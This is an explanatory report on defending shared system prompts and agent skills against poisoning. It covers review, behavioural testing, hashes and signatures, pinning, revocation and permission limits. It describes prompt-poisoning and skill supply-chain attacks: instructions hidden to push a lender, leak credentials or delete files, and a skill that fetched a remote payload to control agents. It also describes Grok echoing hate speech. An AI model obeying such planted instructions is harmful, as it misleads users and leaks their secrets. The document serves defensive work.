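Any change to settings, scripts, permissions or web addresses needs approval from two people, even if the scanner finds no problem. So does any wording about money, health, law or voting. A second reviewer should also always check any instruction to keep something from the user. Changes to the review rules should get the same check, since an attacker could otherwise remove the need for a second reviewer and then submit a poisoned prompt.

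The second reviewer should be independent of both the author and the first reviewer, and should record a judgement before reading the first reviewer's. Two reviewers employed by the lender would be no better than one. In a repository where some organisations can veto a release, the second reviewer could come from one of them, so that the organisation can raise objections before the merge rather than block the release afterwards.

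A second reviewer of the mathematics tutor prompt might ask why it mentions loans, and the contributor would have to answer publicly. But two careful reviewers could still approve a prompt like Pham and Le's, because the harm appears only in the model's answers, which they would see only by testing the prompt.

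## Testing a prompt's behaviour before release

Reviewers who only read a prompt have to guess what a model will do with it, and can guess wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail, and text between the agent's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained about quality, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it.

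xAI had a worse result in July 2025, when Grok posted hate speech on X. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed several ordinary-looking instructions, including one to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. When a thread was already hateful, Grok joined in. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking how the answers change.

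Disguised prompts are even harder to judge by reading. Pham and Le gave their poisoned prompts to four automated checks, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and each flagged fewer than 7% of them. But GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from ECLIPSE, an older attack that fills a prompt with gibberish.

### Running both versions on the same questions

A behavioural test runs the old and new versions of the tutor's prompt on the same questions and compares the answers. The model, its settings, the text in the blanks and the scoring must stay the same, or the tester can't tell whether the prompt caused a difference. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI models that learn to predict what happens next in an environment, found that revising the test software changed which tests a model passed, even though the model hadn't changed.

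A model can give different answers to the same prompt under identical settings, even at temperature 0. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiny rounding errors can change an answer, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. The tester should therefore start by running the old version of the prompt twice and comparing the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Any difference between those two runs is noise, and a difference between the old and new versions is meaningful only if it is clearly larger.

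A tester with no earlier version can only compare the prompt with a plain one for the same job, which is a weaker test because harmless prompts also differ from each other.

### Choosing the questions

Most of the questions should resemble normal use. The school could take real questions from pupils, remove the personal data, and add any question that has exposed a failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping such a set unchanged, so that each new version is tested on the same questions as the last. If some pupils write in another language, the set should include that language.

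Testers also need to ask the mathematics tutor about money, health, law and voting, because algebra questions alone will not show what it says about topics such as loans.

Each sensitive question should appear in several wordings, because a single wording might not trigger the poison. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions. Answers to the different wordings tend to agree, so he treats all six as one question in his statistics.

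If the prompt controls an agent, the tester has to let the agent use its tools, in an isolated environment with fake passwords. The tester should then check files, records and network connections as well as the answer, because Hao and colleagues' agents often did both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

Some tests should be long conversations, including a few that begin with several ordinary turns and a few that begin with hostile ones. *System Prompt Poisoning* found that false examples planted in a system prompt did more damage when earlier exchanges remained in the conversation, because the model extended the false pattern to new subjects. Grok's July failure also depended on what other people had already written.

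Skills add another difficulty because an agent may load several at once, and one can change how the agent follows another. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests for all existing skills whenever someone adds a new one. OpenClaw's public collection has more than 10,000 skills, which form about 50 million pairs. That is too many to test, so the paper suggests testing a sample. None of the systems it surveyed ran such tests.

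### Scoring the answers and blocking a release

Two good answers can use different words, so the scoring has to look for differences that matter. A program can check a calculation or count how often the tutor names a company. A person or another model has to judge subtler differences, such as whether an answer plays down the cost of a loan. Preferably, the judge doesn't know which version produced which answer.

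Kaplan argues that most of a judge model's mistakes cancel out when the same judge scores both versions. They don't cancel if the judge can't detect the kind of harm that the new version causes. He also found, in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, that two shifted clearly while the overall score stayed the same. The school should therefore report each topic separately.

Scoring each topic separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 topics and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Retesting a suspicious topic with new questions is better than rejecting the prompt at once.

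*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as an open question which changes should count as failures. The rules in this table are a judgement about what would suit a repository like the tutor's.

| What the test finds | What happens to the release |
|---|---|
| An action nobody requested, a leaked test password, or a connection to an undeclared address | Blocked, even if it happened only once |
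| A new false or one-sided answer on a sensitive topic | Blocked if it recurs with new wordings or on a second run |
| A drop in ordinary accuracy beyond the noise | Blocked until the contributor finds the cause |
| Different wording with the same content | Allowed |

The third rule would also have blocked Anthropic's word limit, which was no attack. That seems right, because pupils get worse answers either way.

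Running the full test on every small edit may cost too much. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing programs that sort text into categories, runs a small sample of its questions on each pull request and the full set before a release. It also stores a hash of the test files.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose a tester draws questions at random from a pool in which a share q would trigger the poison. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the tester needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) questions, which is roughly 3/q when q is small.

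| Share of questions that set off the poison | Chance that 1,000 questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |

By the same calculation, if n independent questions produce no bad answer, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The limit is 1% after a clean result on 300 questions and 0.1% after one on 3,000. A tutor that answers 20,000 questions a day could pass the larger test and still give up to 20 poisoned answers a day.

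These figures assume that the poison works every time and that the scoring always detects it. If the poison works half the time and the judge detects half of the bad answers, only a quarter of the questions that match the trigger will reveal the poison. Finding a trigger with a q of 0.1% would then take about 12,000 questions.

The more serious problem is that an attacker doesn't choose a trigger at random. If the test contains only mathematics questions and the trigger is a question about loans, q is zero for the test questions, and running a million of them would reveal nothing. Related questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Writing 500 questions in six wordings each produces 3,000 prompts, but a cautious tester would apply the rule of three to 500, which gives a limit of 0.6%.

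An attacker who can read the test set can do even better. Pham and Le's method already tunes a prompt to preserve the answers to a list of benign questions, and the attacker can use a repository's public test as that list.

### Hidden questions

A repository can keep some of its test questions secret. It could publish a few examples, along with a hash of the secret file so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed it. The contributor should learn only whether the prompt passed. Otherwise, an attacker could submit many variants of a prompt and use their scores to work out what the test contains.

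There is some indirect evidence that hidden questions help, since Pham and Le's prompts lost accuracy on questions the researchers hadn't used to prepare them. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker who had the exact questions could have removed that loss. However, hiding a set of mathematics questions doesn't make it any better at finding a trigger about loans.

Hidden questions may also become less useful as they age. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested models that someone had retrained to misbehave on a secret trigger. Feeding a model's own answers back to it as new questions exposed these triggers more reliably than repeating a fixed list of questions. The method might work less well here, because the poison in the study was in the model rather than the prompt, but it takes little effort and can reach subjects the tester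 didn't think of.

Researchers have done much more work on detecting poisoned models than poisoned prompts. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 poisoned models for testing detectors, some of which score very differently from normal on truthfulness tests. It assumes that the defender has no clean model to compare with. A maintainer who has the previous version of a prompt is in a better position because they can compare the new version with it.

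### Questions about likely targets

A tester can also concentrate on subjects that an attacker would care about, which raises q, the chance that a test question triggers the poison. If one loan question in ten triggers it, asking 29 loan questions gives a 95% chance of finding it, even if pupils rarely ask about loans.

Pham and Le's results support this approach, because their poisoned prompts still worked when the target question was reworded. The tester therefore has to ask the right question, but not in the attacker's exact words. However, the target might be as narrow as Christian Doppler's nationality, which no reasonable list of sensitive topics would include. Pham and Le think the poison also disturbs related facts, though they didn't measure this directly. If it does, other questions about physicists might have given a clue.

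With 3,000 questions, a school could cover 20 topics with 150 questions each. A clean result would then put an upper limit of about 2% on q within each topic. This limit is looser than 0.1%, but it applies to the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The school should probably use about half of its questions this way and keep the rest for ordinary use, where they can also reveal a loss of accuracy.

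### A drop in ordinary accuracy

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still check whether the prompt lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as most of Pham and Le's prompts did.

Testers can find a small drop in accuracy by comparing the two versions question by question. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one version gets right. Suppose that on 200 questions the new version loses 30 answers that the old one had right and gains 10 that the old one had wrong, so accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, each of the 40 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 30 or more losses would occur only about once in a thousand tests.

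The number of questions needed depends on the size of the drop, d, and on the share of questions whose score changes in either direction, f. With n questions and no real drop, chance typically moves the measured difference by about √(f/n). For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, d must be about 2.49 times that amount, so n ≈ 6.18 × f/d².

| Real drop in accuracy | Share of questions whose score changes | Questions needed |
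|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | about 250 |
| 5 points | 30% | about 740 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 50 |
| 20 points | 50% | about 80 |

Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical share of answers that change when someone compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Rewording a prompt probably changes more, since at least 24% of the answers changed in Mushkani's pilot, so the larger figures are safer. They also fit *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos. The audit could reliably detect differences of about 8 to 10 points with 200 questions and just over 4 points with 900.

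When Pham and Le counted only exact matches with the right answer, seven of their eight models scored between 8 and 25 points lower on benign questions with the poisoned prompt than with the ordinary one. About 300 questions would usually be enough to detect even the smallest of these drops. Some of the loss may come from longer answers, which fail an exact match even when they are correct. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, gained almost 8 points, so a tester who relied on accuracy would have approved the poisoned prompt as an improvement.

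If good questions are scarce, the tester can ask each one several times and average the scores. In a worked example with 198 questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates that ten answers to each question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeating questions does little to help find a trigger, which requires different ones. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. This saves money when measuring accuracy but could remove the question an attacker has chosen, such as the one about Doppler's nationality, which was easy until someone poisoned the prompt.

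### Rewriting the prompt before use

If the poison in a prompt depends on exact wording, having a model rewrite the prompt might remove the poison. To test this, Pham and Le had GPT-4o mini either correct the errors in a poisoned prompt or paraphrase the whole text.

In this test, a model chose between a true answer and the attacker's false one. Correction and paraphrasing weakened the attack but did not stop it. DeepSeek 7B's score for the false answer was 58.9 under the poisoned prompt and 55.8 after correction. Paraphrasing reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score from 73.0 to 64.3, still well above the 41.5 it got under an ordinary prompt.

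Pham and Le make the same claim about answers in the model's own words, but their evidence is weak. Qwen's score for the false answer was 58.4 after paraphrasing, compared with 58.6 under an ordinary prompt. Paraphrasing may have removed what little effect the poison had, but it also lowered Qwen's score on benign questions from 41.6 to 22.8. Correcting the errors did about as much harm.

The attack mostly failed when Pham and Le stopped their method from using typos to build the prompt, but correcting typos afterwards was less effective. Typos seem to help an attacker find harmful wording, which then works without them.

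Rewriting a prompt does not remove a plain instruction to praise a lender. Pham and Le told the paraphrasing model to preserve every instruction, as any user would want, so it would preserve that one too. The rewritten prompt is also a new version that nobody has reviewed, so a school that uses this defence should commit the new text and test it like any other change. The school should still reject any prompt it has reason to suspect.

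### Testing again when the model changes

These results apply only to the model the tester used. *System Prompt Poisoning* includes an attack in which the system prompt contains worked examples with correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. The attack usually worked on models that answer without reasoning first, worked moderately well on large reasoning models, and had little effect on a small reasoning model. A school could test such a prompt on the small model, find it harmless, later move to a larger model, and start giving pupils wrong answers even though nobody had edited the prompt.

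The risk-based framework recommends repeating the whole frozen test whenever the model, the prompt template or the collection of documents behind the system changes. After the April incident, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Operators don't always know that the model has changed. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The school should use a dated version of the model if the provider offers one, and otherwise repeat a short test every week or so.

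Changing a model's settings can affect its behaviour as much as switching to a new model. Kaplan retrained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, it appeared to behave no worse than a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan altered the model rather than its prompt, so poisoned prompts may not follow this pattern. Testing with reasoning both on and off is still worthwhile, because operators often turn reasoning down to save money and the second test only doubles the cost.

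The maintainers of a public repository can't test a prompt on every model that people might use, but they can record which models and settings they tested, when, and with what results, next to each version of the prompt. Anyone who loads the prompt on another model should treat it as untested.

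## Releasing, pinning and withdrawing versions

A tester's results are useful to the school only if the school's software loads the same text the tester used. Maintainers can give the school a way to check this when they release a version. They also need a way to withdraw a version if it turns out to be harmful.

### Hashes, tags and signatures

A hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. For modern methods such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash. If the school keeps the hash of the tutoring prompt it approved, its software can calculate the hash of each download and reject any that doesn't match. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, identifies every commit by a hash of this kind.

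Someone with enough access can usually move a tag to another commit, so loading a prompt by its tag pins the prompt only if the platform blocks this.

A maintainer digitally signs the hash of a release with a private key, a secret code that only they should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature is good evidence of approval only if nobody has stolen the key and the maintainer signs just the releases that reviewers have approved.

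| Check | What it shows if it succeeds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the school's record | The text is the same, character for character | Who wrote the text |
| The tag leads to a version | Which version has that name now | Which version had that name yesterday |
| The signature is valid | Someone with the private key signed this text | Whether that person read it carefully, or stole the key |

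None of these checks shows that a prompt is safe. If both reviewers missed the sentence about the lender, the poisoned release would still have a correct hash and a valid signature. NVIDIA's guide to checking its skills, *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, includes the same warning: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### From approval to the user's check

Suppose the reviewers have approved version 1.1.0 of the tutor. A program lists everything that affects the tutor's behaviour in one file, the release manifest. It contains the hashes of the template, the settings and any scripts, along with the model's provider and dated version, the rules for each blank, and the date the approval expires. A maintainer checks the manifest against the approved commit, then signs the manifest. If the maintainer signed only the template, an attacker could change the server address in the settings, as in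 AgentSmith, and the signature would still be valid.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a similar signed record for whole agents. The record ties an agent to a named model version and to a hash of each of its skills, and the agent loses its access if its skills stop matching the record. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing the hash. Hosted models have the same weakness. The tutor's manifest can name the model the maintainers tested, but the school has to trust the provider to run it.

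The maintainers can't sign the filled-in text because it doesn't exist yet. They can sign a rule that the school year must be a number from 1 to 13, which leaves no room for an instruction, but no such rule would work for a worksheet. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* leaves an agent's memories and preferences out of the hash. This is sensible because they change constantly, but it makes a valid record no evidence against injection. The school therefore needs a secure log of the filled-in text as well. A hash of that text would let the school confirm a copy later, but not recover the text.

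NVIDIA tells its publishers to sign a skill last, after they have scanned it, dealt with the findings and written a description. The signature covers the whole folder, and a strict check fails if anyone has added a file since. To verify the skill, a user needs the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the public key and is available from NVIDIA's skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who controlled that repository could replace the skills and the certificate together, so it is safer to keep a trusted copy of the certificate than to download it for every check.

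The school's software then checks the signature on the manifest with its stored copy of the public key, recalculates the hashes, confirms that nobody has withdrawn the version, and only then fills in the school year. If a check fails, it should keep using the last good version and alert someone.

A person should confirm each signature. If Amazon's release process had signed releases automatically in July 2025, the malicious version of its coding assistant extension would have had a valid signature.

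Private keys are a target for thieves. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys by giving the signer a certificate that soon expires and recording each signature in a public log. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* recommends it for agent cards, the files that describe an agent to other software, because otherwise an operator can't detect that someone has changed a card after its release. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes the same method for a directory of agents. The user's software checks the hash, the certificate and the log entry. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

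The AGNTCY directory may still publish a record without a signature if a step fails, and each user's software then accepts or rejects it. A school that accepts unsigned prompts gains nothing from signing, since an attacker can leave the signature out.

### The tools available and their use

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of `gh skill`, a command for installing and publishing skills. A user can pin a skill to a tag or a commit, and a publisher can make releases immutable so even an administrator can't change them later. The command also writes the skill's origin and the hash of its source folder into SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill when someone copies it to another project.

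Pinning to the tag of an immutable release protects people against changes to that release, but not against poison already in it. GitHub claims that people who pin this way are "fully protected" if an attacker takes over the repository, but it also warns that it doesn't verify skills and that they may contain prompt injections or malicious scripts.

The origin record is stored inside SKILL.md, so anyone who can edit that file can also edit the record. Because `gh skill` changes SKILL.md during installation, a strict NVIDIA check of the installed folder would presumably fail even if nobody had tampered with it. A user of both tools could check the signature on the download before installing, then record the hash of the installed folder separately.

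Nobody seems to have counted how many shared prompts or skills have signatures, but the number is probably small. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity. Of the marketplaces studied in *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only ClawHub provided version numbers. Most of its software engineering skills had never gone past their first version, and some of the longer histories were repeated releases with no real changes, so a high version number is poor evidence of careful maintenance.

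These signing tools are for skills and agents. For ordinary prompts, hamel.dev's *Q: How should I version and manage prompts?* (2025) recommends keeping the text in Git and releasing it with the application's code. A school that did this would know which prompt went with each version of its software, and restoring an earlier version would also restore its prompt. Separate prompt platforms are easier for teachers to use, but they often can't run the rest of the application, so a teacher can't fully test a prompt there.

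A customer can also pay someone else to check skills. Chainguard's *agent skills* describes a public catalogue of skills that the security company has "hardened", and private registries where customers can have their own skills hardened. Customers then have to trust one vendor instead of thousands of unknown authors.

### The newest version or a pinned one

Software that always loads the newest version gets malicious edits as quickly as corrections. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, recommends pinning for this reason.

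Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack that shows both the value and the danger of pinning. A family of skills on skills.sh imitated those for an AI tool called Paperclip. The skills had been gathering installations while they were clean, and on 11 July 2026 the attackers added malware that stole passwords and keys. By 2 August, the family's counters showed more than 1.7 million installations. The counters don't measure unique users, and some installations came before the malware, so the number of victims is unknown.

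A user who had pinned a clean version before 11 July would have kept it, but anyone who installed and pinned one of the skills on 12 July would have kept the malware.

The school could also wait a few weeks before adopting each new version, so other people have time to find problems. In this case, two weeks wouldn't have been enough, since the malware was available for about three. Waiting also delays genuine fixes. If the school makes an exception for urgent fixes, someone has to read them especially carefully, because an attacker can easily label a poisoned version as a security fix.

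Pinning to a hash also helps when a repository changes hands. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills hosted on GitHub. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. This affected 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A hijacker could publish new text under the old name but couldn't give it the old hash, so software pinned to that hash would report an error.

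The school needs its own copy of any version it pins, because the original may disappear. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to collect the skills listed on the marketplaces, 21,800 were no longer in their repositories.

### What pinning doesn't cover

A hash covers only the files that went into it. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a June 2026 test in which researchers at Air Security got a skill past the reviewers of a community repository and advertised it on Instagram. The skill told the agent to consult a web page for documentation, and every scanner the researchers tried found nothing wrong with the skill. Once people had installed it, the researchers put their payload on the page. This gave them control of more than 26,000 agents without changing the skill's hash.

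The same company scanned 142,836 skills and found 17,822 that relied on outside instructions someone could change in this way. A maintainer can solve the problem by copying the documentation into the signed folder. If the information has to be current, such as today's exchange rates, the agent should treat it as untrusted data.

Scripts often also load software packages from elsewhere. If a script names a package without a version, an attacker can publish a malicious version of that package after the review, and the agent will install it the next time it runs the script. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and takes the author almost no effort. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of software dependencies, points out that pinning only the packages a script names isn't enough, because those packages load others. It argues that helping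 important projects improve their security protects more people than each user pinning separately.

Pinning can also preserve old flaws. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub in March 2026. Among skills whose packages they could identify, 49.6% relied on a package version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of those cases, the flaw was already public when the author published the skill, so a user who pinned the skill on its first day would have pinned the flaw too.

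Most of these flaws matter little in practice, because text from the agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Withdrawing every skill with an outdated package would remove about half of the skills with identifiable packages but prevent few attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues advise registries to concentrate on flaws in a skill's own scripts. They confirmed such flaws in 315 skills, tried to exploit 22 of them in a sandbox, and succeeded with 21.

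The school should also keep updating the software around a pinned prompt. For example, it gets the fix for CVE-2026-45134 only if it updates its LangSmith library.

### Revocation lists and expiry dates

If someone finds the lender sentence in version 1.1.0 after its release, the maintainers can publish a clean version 1.1.1. But a school that has pinned 1.1.0 will keep loading the poisoned text, and the signature on that version will still be valid because the discovery doesn't affect it.

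A revocation list fixes this. It contains the hash of every withdrawn version, and the software checks it before loading a prompt. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for agents, keeps the content of each version unchanged under its hash and stores the version's status separately, so the registry can mark a version as withdrawn without changing the text.

The registry's status has no effect on software that never checks it. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the specification for agent skills includes no way to send a withdrawal to copies already installed. GitHub's update command skips pinned skills, and its announcement describes no separate warning for users who have pinned a bad one. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills after the July attack, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users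 still had to delete their own copies.

The list needs protection, since an attacker could block it or supply an old copy. The maintainers should sign and date it, and the school should decide in advance what its software does when it can't get a recent copy. A mathematics tutor could reasonably keep running for a day, but an agent that makes payments should stop.

Forced expiry works without a network connection. Approval of a pinned version lapses after a fixed period, say 30 days, and the software stops loading that version until someone renews the approval. Renewal helps only if that person first checks for reported problems. The software should warn the school well before the approval lapses, so that there is time to check and the tutor doesn't stop during exam week.

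The two methods differ in how long they can leave a bad version in use. If the software loads the tutor's prompt 40 times an hour, checking the list once a day allows up to 960 more loads after the withdrawal, while a 30-day expiry period allows up to 28,800. The school should use the list as its main protection and the expiry date in case the list fails.

Li, Wu and colleagues also suggest tying a user's approval to the hash of the version they approved, so that the approval can't carry over to an edited skill. Users would then have to approve every update, and many would soon approve them without reading. The software could instead ask only about large changes, but this seems a mistake for prompts, because it could miss a change as small as the sentence about the lender. It would be safer to ask about every change in the wording and show only the lines that changed.

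### Withdrawing a version

The work begins with a report. A parent might send the maintainers the tutor's answer praising a lender, along with the question and, if the software displays it, the prompt version. The repository should offer a private way to report problems, since the conversation may contain personal details.

The maintainers then quarantine the version, which means blocking it from release and use while they review it. They shouldn't wait for proof, because they can reverse a quarantine but can't take back answers that pupils have already read. Returning the tutor to the last good version during the review keeps it running, so that nobody can shut it down by sending a false report.

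Next, the maintainers compare versions to find the commit that introduced the sentence, then check what else the same account changed. The school searches its logs for answers that came from the bad versions, starting with any about loans. The search works only if the school logged the prompt version with each answer.

If a skill ran code, the user has to search the whole machine. Zenity Labs advises people who loaded the malicious versions to treat the agent and its host computer as compromised. The user also has to inspect CLAUDE.md and similar files, because instructions the skill wrote there can remain after it is removed, and replace any passwords or keys the skill could have read.

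The maintainers roll back by publishing the last good text under a new version number. Moving the 1.1.0 tag back to the old text would leave two different prompts with the same name, which would confuse anyone reading the logs. They should rerun the tests, because the older text may have problems that later versions fixed, or the model may have changed since.

The maintainers notify everyone who loads the prompt, and the school notifies the people who received bad answers. A pupil who chose a loan on the tutor's advice still needs a correction after the prompt is fixed. The maintainers' notice should include the hash of the bad version so that other organisations can search for it.

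Finally, the maintainers record what happened, when, and why. Mushkani (2025) proposes a public marker for withdrawn prompts. The marker should distinguish safety problems from other reasons for withdrawal, such as a "prompt strike", his term for authors temporarily withdrawing their prompts to protest against misuse. Otherwise, operators may ignore both kinds of withdrawal.

Maintainers can't delete forks (independent copies of a repository) or other people's copies of a single prompt, and Holzbauer and colleagues found many of the same skills on several marketplaces. After the July attack, the platforms removed the malicious entries within 12 hours of hearing about them, according to Li, Wu and colleagues, but copies survived on other sites and on users' machines. Searching for the bad version's hash finds only exact copies, because even one extra space changes the hash, so maintainers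 should also search for the harmful sentence.

### The Prompt Commons incident test

Mushkani made up 50 harmful incidents for each of his three governance states. Each incident was reported, quarantined, fixed and closed, and he calculated the time to remediation from the report to the logged resolution.

| Governance state | Mean time to remediation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 30.5 hours | ± 8.9 hours |
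| Curated | 11.8 hours | ± 3.2 hours |
| Veto-enabled | 5.6 hours | ± 1.5 hours |

These times follow from Mushkani's assumptions about how each workflow operates. The incidents were invented, and nobody reported a real prompt or waited for a real maintainer. In his 2026 paper, Mushkani calls the exercise a stress test of the workflow, not a field estimate. In his 2025 paper, he concludes that the curated and veto-enabled states "accelerate remediation when harms occur", but invented incidents can't establish that.

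A real veto could easily slow the response. Organisations may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and an appeal that took the full 72 hours would last more than twice the longest average in the table. To find out which state is fastest, researchers would have to plant harmless test incidents in working repositories and time the response.

### Exposure before and after the report

We can still use the times to estimate how much a faster response could achieve. Suppose again that the software loads the tutor's prompt 40 times an hour, and that the bad version stays in use until the maintainers log a resolution. After the report, the software would load the bad version another 40 × 30.5 = 1,220 times under the open rules, 472 times under the curated rules and 224 times under the veto-enabled rules.

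The bad version was also in use before anyone reported it. If it was loaded r times per hour for D hours before the report and R hours from the report to the resolution, it was loaded r × (D + R) times in total.

| Time before the report | Total loads, open | Total loads, curated | Total loads, veto-enabled | Reduction from open to veto-enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,220 | 472 | 224 | 82% |
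| 1 day | 2,180 | 1,432 | 1,184 | 46% |
| 10 days | 10,820 | 10,072 | 9,824 | 9% |
| 30 days | 30,020 | 29,272 | 29,024 | 3% |

If the poison goes unnoticed for ten days, the fastest workflow reduces total exposure by only about 9%. Under the open rules, noticing it about 25 hours sooner would achieve the same reduction.

A quick quarantine would also remove most of the difference between the workflows. If the maintainers quarantine the bad version within an hour of the report, it is loaded only 40 more times, however long they take to write a fix and close the case. They should therefore record the time to quarantine separately from the time to remediation. Pinned users benefit from the quarantine only if their software checks the revocation list.

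If only one load in a thousand leads to a question that triggers the poison, about 11 of the 10,820 loads in the ten-day case would produce a bad answer. This low rate limits the harm to pupils, but it also means the poison could go unnoticed for a long time. At 40 loads an hour, the tutor would give a bad answer about once every 25 hours. If one recipient in ten recognised the problem and reported it, the first report would take an average of 250 hours, or a little over ten days.

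If one recipient in five reported it instead, the average wait would fall to 125 hours, which would prevent 5,000 loads. Switching from the open workflow to the veto-enabled one would prevent 996 loads. A school with limited time should probably start by giving pupils a button to report an answer and making sure someone reads the reports.

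## Limiting what a prompt can do once it is loaded

A poisoned prompt can run for days before anyone reports it, so an operator has to limit what it can do in that time. Suppose a school office uses an agent that summarises documents and emails each summary to the head teacher. The agent follows a shared skill to which someone has added three instructions: send any passwords to an outside address, delete each document after summarising it, and understate the cost of any offer from a certain lender.

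### What the agent can reach

According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), installing the skill lets it direct the agent's existing powers, persistently and without asking the user to confirm each action. Installation adds no new powers, but the existing ones are often extensive because many agents run directly on the user's computer and can read its files, stored keys and settings.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP for code and wording that handled passwords or keys. They then ran the 3,156 matching skills in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 exposed credentials. They judged 83 of these malicious and attributed the other 437 to careless developers.

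The most common mistake, accounting for 73.5% of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, was leaving in a line of test code that prints a key to the screen. Agent software copies a script's printed output into the model's input, so the key ends up there too. An attacker may therefore not need to know where the office keeps its keys. If a careless skill has printed one, a poisoned skill in the same session could presumably get the model to pass it on.

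Chen, Zhang and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked credentials during normal execution. That seems too high, because their classification puts 237 skills in a group that leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs. Those skills qualified because they leaked after the researchers planted hostile text in something the skills read. The remaining 283, still more than half, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

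### How models rank instructions

One common defence against injection puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. In the school office, the markers would go around the document but not the poisoned skill. Putting markers around the skill as well wouldn't help much, because a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

Another defence trains the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the ranks, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and tool messages from sources such as web pages. If a school built a tutor on an OpenAI model, the school's system prompt would therefore rank as a developer message. In OpenAI's example, the developer tells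 a mathematics tutor not to give away answers, and the model should offer a hint when the user begs for an answer.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
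- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model obeys a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Suppose the tutor's prompt, which ranks above a pupil's messages, contains a poisoned instruction to play down the cost of a loan, and a pupil asks for the full cost. No answer satisfies both, so the model applies the ranking as intended, follows the poisoned instruction and ignores the pupil's request.

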